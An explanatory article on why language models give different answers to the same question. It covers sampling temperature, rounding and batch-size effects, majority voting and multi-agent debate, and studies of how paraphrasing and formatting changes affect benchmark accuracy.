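# Output instability in language models: paraphrases, repeated sampling and multi-agent consensus

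## How a language model arrives at an answer, and how answers are pooled

Output instability is the tendency of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give different answers to the same question. The answer can change when the question is rephrased, or even when the wording stays the same. A common way to deal with this is to collect several answers and keep the most common one. Whether this helps depends on why the answers differ.

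### From tokens to an answer distribution

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several, so "unhappiness" may become "un" and "happiness". Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, puts the usual vocabulary at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred of these steps.

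Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters each pick. If $z_v$ is the score of token $v$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of picking $v$ is

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'}/T)}$$

Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the first scores higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, the first token comes up 73% of the time. At 0.5 it comes up 88% of the time, and at 2 only 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. At zero, the software takes the top token at every step, which is called greedy decoding.

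In practice, temperature gives less control than the formula suggests. Anthropic, which makes Claude, warns in its developer documentation that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of 0.0. The setting has no effect on some reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, describes this in DeepSeek's R1. The service accepted a temperature of zero without an error, but two runs of the same prompt reached the same final answer through derivations that differed token by token.

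A run is one answer that a model generates from one prompt. Because a run contains so many random picks, the prompt does not fix the answer. It fixes a probability for each possible answer, and this set of probabilities is the answer distribution. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$,

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r \,\to\, a} P(r \mid x)$$

where the sum covers every text $r$ that ends in the answer $a$. Nobody can list all those texts, so in practice one runs the prompt many times and counts. The most common answer is the leading answer, and the share of runs that give it is the agreement. Single-run accuracy is the probability that one run is right.

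A single run can badly misrepresent the distribution of a model's answers. A riddle that spread on social media in February 2026 asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model once and then ten more times, through a gateway that his company, Opper, sells. Although neither model changed between runs, Perplexity's Sonar was right on the first call and wrong on all ten later ones, while GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was wrong the first time and then right in six runs out of ten.

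### Where the variation comes from

A model's answers can vary both between wordings of a request and between runs of the same wording. For *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six models on 1 September 2026 for six numbers between 1 and 49. He used four wordings and ran each one 50 times, always in a fresh conversation. When the prompt began "Give me six different random numbers between 1 and 49" and added an instruction about format, xAI's Grok 4.5 returned 36 different sets in 50 runs, and the most common set appeared only four times. When the prompt was "Pick six lottery numbers between 1 and 49", Grok 4.5 returned nine different sets, one of which appeared 36 times.

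The scatter inside each batch of 50 is mainly sampling noise, the variation between runs of one prompt that comes from the random choice of tokens. The jump in agreement from 8% to 72% is a wording effect, a change in the answer distribution caused by rewording the question. Wording effects vary greatly in size between models. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, agreement under the same two wordings was 36% and 32%, a negligible difference of two runs in 50.

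This example calls for caution because the request has no right answer and the two wordings are not strict paraphrases. A strict paraphrase keeps both a question's meaning and its right answer, but only one of these wordings mentions a lottery. Żatuchin also did not check whether the providers reused stored answers to repeated prompts, which would raise agreement.

The third source is serving noise, which is variation between runs of the same prompt caused by rounding differences in the computers that run the model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) lists hardware and batch size (the number of requests a machine processes together) among the factors that affect it. The lottery experiment cannot isolate serving noise because it left the temperature at each provider's default. Isolating it requires repeating the identical prompt at temperature zero.

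*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports such a test on two small models. When the exact prompt was repeated at temperature zero, distinct texts made up about 24% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 9% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Rewording the prompts, still at temperature zero, raised the figures to 57% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. These figures overstate how often the answer itself changed, because two runs can differ in every sentence and still reach the same conclusion.

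A model's average accuracy can stay the same while many of its individual answers change, as long as about as many become right as become wrong. *Dating the Model* (2026) compared how much several changes affected the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a large multiple-choice test. Changing the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question, affected accuracy more than changing the batch size, numerical precision or graphics processor did. Accuracy varied about as much across six wordings of the system prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.78% of the mean. That variation is small, but it doesn't show how many individual answers changed.

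### Ways of pooling answers

The simplest way to pool is a majority vote over runs. One sends the same prompt several times at a temperature above zero, extracts the final answer from each run, and returns the most common one, even if it has less than half the votes. With $m$ runs and final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the vote returns

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if run $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for answers that follow a chain of written reasoning, and the name self-consistency comes from them. They expected it to work because a hard problem usually has several valid routes to its one right answer, while faulty reasoning is less likely to land on the same wrong answer twice.

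In one of their examples, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must work out how far apart the stops are. Under greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B computed 60 − 20 and answered 40. One sampled run computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that reach it, so the single chain that greedy decoding follows may not end in the most probable answer.

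On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, a vote over 40 runs raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that run's text, corrected for length. This scored 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned nearly the same probability to all of its reasoning chains. The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters. Free text first needs a rule for when two answers count as the same.

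Voting over paraphrases means rewording the prompt for each run and tallying the final answers, with the aim of averaging out the effects of wording. Repeated runs of one prompt cannot do this because any bias from its wording affects every run.

A vote over different models puts the same question to several systems, often from different companies, in the hope that they make different mistakes, but they may make the same ones. In the lottery experiment, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.5 both chose the set 7, 14, 23, 31, 42, 48 most often, out of almost 14 million possible sets, though no fact about the world makes that set a better choice than the others. A wrong answer that several runs or models have in common is a shared error, and a vote will count their agreement as support for it.

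In a debate the answers influence one another before anyone counts them. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the procedure:

1. Several instances of a model answer the question separately.
2. Each instance receives the other instances' answers and reasoning in a new prompt, with a request for an updated answer.
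3. The second step repeats for a fixed number of rounds, and the answer on which the instances have converged is the result.

Du and colleagues illustrate debate between model instances with a question about the total number of gems in a treasure chest, which holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first instance initially answered 225 and the second 595, which is correct. After one exchange the first changed its answer to 560, having corrected the rubies but not the emeralds, and after another it reached 595. Du and colleagues mostly used three instances and two rounds, and the instances almost always converged. They also found the instances rather "agreeable", which they suspected came from training on human feedback. Unanimity at the end of a debate is therefore weaker evidence than unanimity among separate runs, because instances that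 tend to give way will end up agreeing whether or not the answer is right.

### Stable answers and right answers

An answer is stable if nearly every run gives it, whether or not it is right. The table shows four models from Wunderlich's test of the car-wash riddle, one for each combination of whether the answer was stable over ten runs and whether the most common answer was right.

| | Leading answer right ("drive") | Leading answer wrong ("walk") |
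|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Claude Opus 4.6: right in 10 of 10 runs | GPT-5.2: right in 0 of 10 |
| **Unstable** | GPT-5: right in 7 of 10 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: right in 4 of 10 |

A majority vote over these runs would give the right answer for GPT-5, which was correct in 70% of its runs, and the wrong answer for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose four correct runs (40%) would be outvoted. It would not change the result for GPT-5.2.

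Of the 53 models, five were right in all ten runs and 33 were wrong in all ten. Someone who trusted a model because it repeated itself would have trusted 38 models, 33 of them wrong. The riddle became famous because chatbots failed it, so this proportion is not typical of questions in general. Ten runs is also a small sample, since a model that is right 90% of the time will still answer all ten correctly in about a third of such tests.

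Rewording the riddle does not expose the error either. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the car wash 100 metres away and worded the riddle six ways. They computed the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the final word directly, rather than sampling answers. Six of the seven open-weight (publicly downloadable) models they tested gave "walk" the higher probability in all six phrasings.

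The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured "drive" in all six, yet in Wunderlich's test the same model answered correctly in only one of ten runs. The two tests used different distances and wording, and Wunderlich's prompt required written reasoning, whereas Li and colleagues measured the answer without any. It is unclear which difference mattered, but an answer distribution applies to one exact prompt, not to a model in general. GPT-OSS-120B's preference for driving also may not have depended on where the car was. Its preference for walking was weak even when the errand was a coffee ten metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it favour driving.

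### The tests that recur

Most of the research on instability and voting uses a handful of standard tests with answers that a program can mark:

- **MMLU** has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from online sources such as practice exams, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). In the usual format, which *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) describes, the prompt shows five solved examples and then a question with four options.
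- **GPQA Diamond** has 198 graduate-level science questions, also with four options.
- **AIME** is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

Agreement between runs is more informative for some answer formats than others. If two runs each pick a wrong option at random on a four-option question, they will pick the same one a third of the time. On AIME, two random wrong guesses would hardly ever match, so when several runs agree on a wrong number, something other than chance caused the agreement.

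## How a small change becomes a different answer

A rounding error and a reworded question can change a model's answer in the same way. Either one shifts the scores of the possible next tokens. If a different token now has the highest score, the software may append that token instead, and the model then computes every later score from a different text.

### Near-ties between tokens

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, illustrate the first step with the unfinished sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". Suppose "eggs" scores 5.00, "butter" scores 4.95, and no other token is plausible. The gap between the two highest scores is the margin, $g$. With two tokens and a temperature of 1, the usual formula for the leading token's probability reduces to

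$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

Suppose a disturbance lowers the margin by 0.08. The table compares its effect on this near-tie with its effect on a token that has a clear lead.

| | Margin before | Probability before | Margin after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Near-tie** | 0.05 | 51.2% | −0.03 | 49.3% |
| **Clear lead** | 4.00 | 98.2% | 3.92 | 98.1% |

Under greedy decoding, the recipe now continues with "butter" instead of "eggs", although the probability of "eggs" fell by only two percentage points. A token with a clear lead would remain the most probable after a change this small.

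Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded a real flip of this kind. A model answered the same question twice under greedy decoding, with different hardware or batch settings. At the first token where the answers differed, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run. In the second run, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The score for "know" had gone from about 0.125 above the score for "have" to very slightly below it.

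After a flip, the new token is part of the input to every later step. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates the possible effects with an agent, a system in which a model's output triggers actions such as database searches, handling a customer's refund dispute. In one run the agent asks a clarifying question, in another it checks the account first, and in a third it recommends passing the case to a human. The result of each action goes into the next prompt, so the runs soon contain different facts as well as different wording.

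### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

A temperature of zero removes the random choice of tokens but leaves serving noise in place. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that has no value between 1 and 1.0078. Yuan and colleagues give an example in this format with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

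$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078$$

$$(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1$$

The exact sum is 1.0043. In the first order, the two small numbers add up to just over half the distance from 1 to 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. In the second, the small numbers are added separately, and each is too small to change the total, which stays at 1. FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, gives the same total in both orders.

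*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that a common explanation for why the order varies is wrong for ordinary text generation. According to that explanation, the cores of a graphics processor work in parallel, and the total depends on which core finishes first. But repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives bit-for-bit identical results. The result did change when a single row was multiplied by a matrix as part of a batch of 2,048 rows instead of alone.

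The software divides the work differently depending on the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and adds up the subtotals. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. A computation is batch-invariant if the result for one request doesn't depend on the size of the batch, and the usual software for serving models lacks this property. Since the size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service, the rounding for the same prompt can change from one minute to the next.

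To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model. The runs produced 80 different texts, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct. The 992 must have diverged again later, since the most common text appeared only 78 times.

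With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 texts were identical. But the software was slower in a test on a smaller model, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests, even after some optimisation.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports a control experiment that supports this account, using a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 32,640 token positions. The top token never changed when each text was processed alone twice. It changed 62 times between processing alone and processing in a batch of 32, always at a margin below 0.05. In a related test, texts of 512 tokens showed no rounding differences at any batch size, while texts of 256 tokens showed them at about half of all positions. A test that uses only one text length can therefore miss serving noise altogether.

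### How often rounding changes the text

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured margins and rounding shifts on the same scale. They ran three models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on three types of Nvidia graphics processor using greedy decoding. The median margin was between 4 and 19, so most tokens were unlikely to change. But about 1% of positions were within 0.1 of a tie, and in BF16 changing the processor typically shifted the margin by 0.063.

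So few risky positions are enough because answers are long. If each token has a probability $p$ of flipping, the probability that at least one of $L$ tokens flips is

$$1 - (1 - p)^L$$

For small $x$, the share of positions with a margin below $x$ was roughly $0.1x$, so a shift of 0.063 exceeds the margin at about 0.6% of positions. Half of all shifts widen the margin, so $p$, the chance of a flip at any one position, is about 0.3%. The chance of at least one flip is then about 61% in an answer of 300 tokens and 96% in one of 1,000.

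These figures fit what Cooper and colleagues observed. Depending on the model and the test, at least one pair of processors produced different texts for 31% to 100% of problems. Their more detailed calculation predicted rates that were too high by a median factor of 1.5.

Texts that differ in wording can still give the same answer. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a set of 500 maths problems, over 90% of the texts diverged in BF16, but the standard deviation of accuracy was only about one percentage point, although some changes in individual answers may have cancelled out. On the 2024 AIME competition the standard deviation was nine points, which is fewer than three answers because the competition has 30 problems.

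Engineers can reduce divergence by increasing precision or fixing the order of additions. When Yuan and colleagues computed in FP32, only 2.2% of the texts on the 500 problems diverged. However, Cooper and colleagues found that increasing precision tenfold makes flips about ten times rarer but never eliminates them. They instead fixed the order of additions in the main matrix multiplications on every processor. Across 12 combinations of model and test, only one problem still diverged, and its final answer did not change.

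A third option is to recompute only the tokens that rounding could change, as *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) does. If rounding can move any score by at most $\varepsilon$, the leading score can fall by $\varepsilon$ while the runner-up rises by $\varepsilon$. Rounding can therefore change which token wins only if the margin between the two scores is at most about $2\varepsilon$, so the software can accept every token with a larger margin without recomputing it.

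Rounding changes the output of greedy decoding only when the top tokens are nearly tied, but under sampling it also affects tokens that have a clear lead. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on MMLU questions, with 50 runs per configuration. Rounding moved token probabilities most when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all when they were close to 0 or 1, although the underlying scores moved by similar amounts across the whole range.

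The pattern comes from how the model converts scores into probabilities. When two tokens are plausible, a small shift $\delta$ in the gap between their scores changes a probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$. A shift of 0.063 therefore changes a probability of 0.5 by about 1.6 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.06 points.

Fu and colleagues infer that serving noise can noticeably affect text at ordinary temperatures, but they measured probabilities, not answers. A probability change of one or two points is small compared with the randomness of sampling. Yuan and colleagues compared accuracy under sampling, and in most cases it varied more between setups in BF16 than in FP32. On AIME, with 16 runs per problem, accuracy in BF16 varied by 0.6 to 1.7 points. With so few problems, chance alone could produce differences of about that size.

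The effect of batch size is also unsettled. Three teams measured different things and got different results. Fu and colleagues changed the other requests in a batch of fixed size and found more variation in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues changed the number of processors and found more variation in smaller batches. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared each batch with a text processed alone and found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64.

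### Training models to widen the margin

The size of the rounding shift depends on the hardware and number format, but the number of near-ties depends on the model, so training can change it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{usual}} + \lambda \max(0,\; m - g)$$

The penalty applies only when the margin $g$ is below a target $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The target is twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured rounding shift, for the same reason that *MarginGate* doubles $\varepsilon$. The penalty widens the gap between the model's own top two tokens, whether or not the first is correct. An earlier version raised the correct token instead, which created new near-ties by lifting tokens from further down the ranking to just below the top token.

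They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with and without the penalty. They then compared the model's output when it processed each question alone and in a batch of 32.

| | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Tokens that flipped, out of about 30,000** | 197 | 128 |
| **Texts that differed** | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| **Accuracy** | 35.94% | 33.06% |

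The penalty reduced flips by 35% but lowered accuracy by almost three points. The remaining flips occurred at the same median margin as before, 0.125, because training does not change the rounding, so a system that recomputes risky tokens would still need about the same threshold. The benefit did not carry over from maths to programming problems. All the trained models had about half a billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for larger ones. The penalty can also make a wrong answer more stable, because it does not depend on which token is correct.

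### How a rewording shifts the scores

A rewording changes the input itself, so it disturbs the scores from the first token of the answer onwards. Inside the model, successive layers turn the prompt into long lists of numbers. The list at the last position, its hidden state, determines the scores of the next token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, asked how much the probability of the right answer can differ between two wordings with hidden states $h_0$ and $h_1$. They used a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the rest of the model as a straight line near $h_0$:

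$$\log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla \log P(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, and the gradient $\nabla \log P$ measures how strongly each number in the hidden state affects the log-probability of $y$. In this approximation, the difference in log-probability between the two wordings is at most the length of the gradient times the distance between their hidden states. If that product were close to zero, both wordings would give the right answer nearly the same probability.

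Liu and Chu calculated the product for 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. From layer to layer, the gradient shrank, but the distance grew by more, so the limit rose. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between two versions of a prompt grew from almost zero to about 70. By contrast, most layers in an image classifier they examined moved pictures of the same kind closer together.

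This analysis allows for a large wording effect but doesn't prove there is one, and its straight-line approximation becomes doubtful over such distances. Liu and Chu got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they ran one version of a prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from the other version, and let the computation continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on a test of school science questions, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without the swap, or a factor of 12 in probability. Swapping a quarter of the way through the layers cut the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, or a factor of about 2.

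The hidden state therefore carries much of the effect of wording. Later swaps worked better, which is less surprising because they leave fewer layers in which the two versions can diverge again.

A difference of 2.49 is about 40 times the typical rounding shift that Cooper and colleagues measured. The comparison is rough because the models and exact quantities differ, but it suggests why a rewording can overturn a lead that is too large for rounding to overturn.

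Liu and Chu also found that in most of the models the template explained more of the variation in raw scores than the question did. This is weaker evidence that templates change answers, because a template can raise the scores of all the options without changing their ranking.

*When Format Changes Meaning* (Kang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines surface changes, which leave the words of the question intact. The researchers combined three formatting choices, including whether to write "Question" or "QUESTION" and whether to put a space after the colon, into eight formats. For each pair of formats, they counted the formatting differences, measured the distance between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's hidden states, and checked whether its answers matched.

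Pairs with more formatting differences had more distant hidden states, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.92 depending on the task. Pairs with more distant hidden states gave matching answers less often, with correlations of −0.31 to −0.64. This second correlation was strongest in the middle layers.

These correlations suggest that format affects the hidden state, which affects the answer, but they don't establish it. Each figure comes from the layer where the correlation was strongest. Liu and Chu's swaps add causal evidence that the hidden state affects the answer, though in other models and mostly for other kinds of change.

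The most disruptive of the three formatting choices varied with the task, the model and the style of prompt. Kang and colleagues also trained the model on all eight formats, then tested it on the same questions in 32 new formats. Accuracy rose from 76% to 92%, as expected for questions the model had trained on, but the share of questions with inconsistent answers also rose, from 18% to 21%.

Like rounding differences, formatting changes are more likely to change an answer when the model's top options are close in probability. In 13 of 17 settings, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered more consistently across formats when it gave its chosen answer a higher probability, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.67.

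### Finding where two runs part

When two runs give different answers, the first token where they differ is the place to compare them. After that token, the model is continuing two different texts, so its scores are no longer comparable between runs. If the service reports token probabilities, the margin at that token is $\ln(p_1/p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest probabilities.

At temperature zero, a fork at a margin of about 0.1 suggests rounding. In Cooper and colleagues' BF16 tests, the median margin at the first fork between two processors was 0.125. A fork at a margin of 2 or 3 needs another explanation, and the first thing to check is whether the prompts were identical. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight compared different prompts. This produced apparent hardware differences on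 up to 37.6% of prompts where there would otherwise have been none. At a temperature of 1, a fork at a margin of 2 is unremarkable, because with two plausible tokens the second is sampled 12% of the time.

Comparing the margins at the fork under two wordings helps explain why their answers differ. If the margin moved by 0.1, the rewording tipped a near-tie, but if it moved by 3, the rewording changed the answer distribution substantially, and small disturbances don't explain the different answer.

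If a model answers with a single option letter and no reasoning before it, the margin at that token is also the margin between the two leading answers, so it directly measures how large a disturbance would change the result. If the model reasons first, the margin at the final token can be misleading, because the reasoning has already determined the answer. A model may give "25" a probability of 99% at the end of one run and "40" a probability of 99% at the end of the next. The margin between answers then has to be estimated from repeated runs, as the difference between the shares of the two most common answers.

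To test whether a fork mattered, one can start several new runs from each side and compare the final answers. If both sides lead to the same mix of answers, the fork was harmless, like the one over Feynman's birthplace. If they lead to different answers and the margin at the fork was tiny, a rounding error was enough to decide the result.

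## Rewording a question and counting the changed answers

A rewording can shift a model's scores far enough to change its answer. To find out how often this happens, researchers take a set of questions and work through five steps:

1. Choose the kinds of change to test.
2. Generate new versions of each question.
3. Check that each version keeps the original's meaning and right answer.
4. Settle on one way of reading and marking the answers, and apply it to every version.
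5. Count the questions whose answers changed, as well as the change in accuracy.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) cites an early finding by Sclar and colleagues that changing only a prompt's format could shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *State of What Art?* (2024) then tested 20 models and called for evaluations to use many wordings instead of one. Later studies report effects ranging from almost nothing to more than 20 points, partly because they carry out the five steps differently.

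### Choosing the kinds of change

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested 15 kinds of change in four groups.

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| **Word-level damage** | Typos, missing small words such as "of", split words, merged words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces |
| **Padding** | Quotation marks, spaces or new lines at both ends of the prompt |
| **Augmentation** | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanatory restatement |
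| **Paraphrase** | New words, new sentence structure, or free rewording |

Only the last group consists of paraphrases in the strict sense. Word-level damage and padding are mostly surface changes, while augmentation adds new text.

Researchers also reorder the options in multiple-choice questions. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), of Nvidia, found that this changed accuracy by up to 6.1% on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, and that paraphrasing the prompts changed accuracy by up to 10% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

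Some studies reword only the instructions around the question, for example by asking for a number instead of a letter. The effects of rewording the question and of rewording the instructions are both usually called "prompt sensitivity", but a model could be sensitive to one and not the other.

### Checking that the meaning survives

Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the pair "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which have the same meaning but no words in common. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice but keeps every other word.

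*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) argues that a model should ignore some edits and respond to others. If a faulty paraphrase drops a "not", the model is right to change its answer, but a careless test will count the change as instability.

Rewording a question can accidentally change its meaning. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reworded questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Software looked up synonyms for medical terms and chose the closest by a numerical measure of similarity. It could replace "fever" with "pyrexia", which means the same thing, but Alkaeed's examples also include replacing "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument.

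Another rewording that is supposed to preserve meaning changes "The physician recommends starting insulin therapy immediately" to "Immediately, the physician recommends initiating insulin therapy". Moving "immediately" changes the meaning from urgent treatment to a quick recommendation.

Alkaeed concludes that minor rewording can change clinical advice, and that models handle word substitutions better than reordered sentences. Both conclusions are weaker if some of the rewordings changed the meaning. The models tested were also old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Synonyms lowered scores for nearly all models, while new sentence structures had mixed effects, so it is unsettled which kind of paraphrase does more harm.

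Large studies rely on language models to write their paraphrases, and *State of What Art?* argued that nobody needs to check them by hand. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases for each of almost 53,000 questions. As evidence of the paraphrases' quality, they note that the first and fifth produced the same average accuracy. This suggests that the paraphrases were about equally good, but it doesn't show that they were faithful, because the averages would also match if each paraphrase were equally likely to garble a question.

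### A careful protocol: ProtectionBench

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked their paraphrases more strictly in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. Their test, ProtectionBench, has 285 prompts in which a person or animal faces little risk and an object is about to be damaged. In one, steady rain falls on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour, and the model must choose which to move under cover first. Models often chose the living creature, and the researchers wanted to know whether this depended on the exact wording.

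Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each prompt once. Its instructions were to keep the numbers, the physical conditions and the order of the two options, and to add no hazards or moral rules. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then judged each rewrite independently on four criteria:

- It had the same meaning.
- It kept the constraints of the task.
- It was natural English.
- It changed the wording substantially.

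The last criterion matters because a near-copy would make any model look stable. If either judge rejected a rewrite on any criterion, the researchers dropped it without trying to repair it. They kept 262 of the 285, read 50 of those themselves, and found no changes in meaning.

Four models answered each accepted rewrite four times. The table shows how often they chose the person or animal.

| | Original wording | Reworded | Change in points (95% interval) |
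|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| **GLM 5.3 Flash** | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| **Kimi K3** | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.0 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| **Jev 1.13** | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

Every interval includes zero, so no shift was statistically reliable. The interval for Jev is wide enough to include a large effect, and the researchers caution that other rewordings might matter.

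A panel of models had labelled the original answers, but GPT-5.6 Terra alone labelled the new free-text ones. This change probably made little difference, because the panel's first two judges had agreed on 99.3% of the answers from models the team accessed through online services.

A more serious limitation is that the table compares overall rates, in which switches in opposite directions cancel out. A count of the switches would also have to account for answers that change by chance, since DeepSeek V4 Pro gave both choices on 35% of the original prompts when asked each one four times.

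### What Brittlebench found

Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues at Meta published in October 2026, covers more models and more kinds of change. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. They used six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and GPQA, and also tested some of the models on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a programming test.

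A change counted as valid if the right answer stayed the same and the question kept the information needed to reach it. For the four changes most likely to destroy meaning, GPT-5 judged 2,400 examples and found five failures, or 0.2%. In one kind of failure, the software had split the phrase "greater than". Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 found almost no failures, most of the disagreements were presumably cases where an expert saw a loss of meaning and GPT-5 did not, so the true failure rate could be several percent. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and about 98% of the human ratings of them were 4 or 5 out of 5.

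The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the most harmful change in each group cost, averaged over the six multiple-choice tests.

| | Word-level damage | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| **GPT-5, minimal reasoning** | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| **Qwen3 32B** | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
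| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level damage lowered every model's accuracy, while paraphrasing hardly changed it for most of them. But the damage was heavy. The typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of being altered, far more than most people's typing would produce. Typos lowered GPT-5's accuracy more than any other change did. They lowered Claude's by 4.3 points, but runs of extra spaces lowered it further. If several percent of the damaged questions had lost their meaning, that would explain part of these losses.

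GPT-5 is the exception on paraphrases, but its loss of 5.7 points may not come entirely from the new wording. Every change outside the padding group lowered its score by at least 3.5 points, and just adding spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7. The 95% interval for the paraphrase loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, so the effect also varied greatly between tests.

The results for paraphrases may also be too favourable. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may make a question easier by rewriting it in more standard language. Llama 3.1 8B scored two to three points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. People who ask a question in their own words may not use such standard language.

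Asking Claude to reason before answering only slightly reduced its average loss from three of the word-level changes, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

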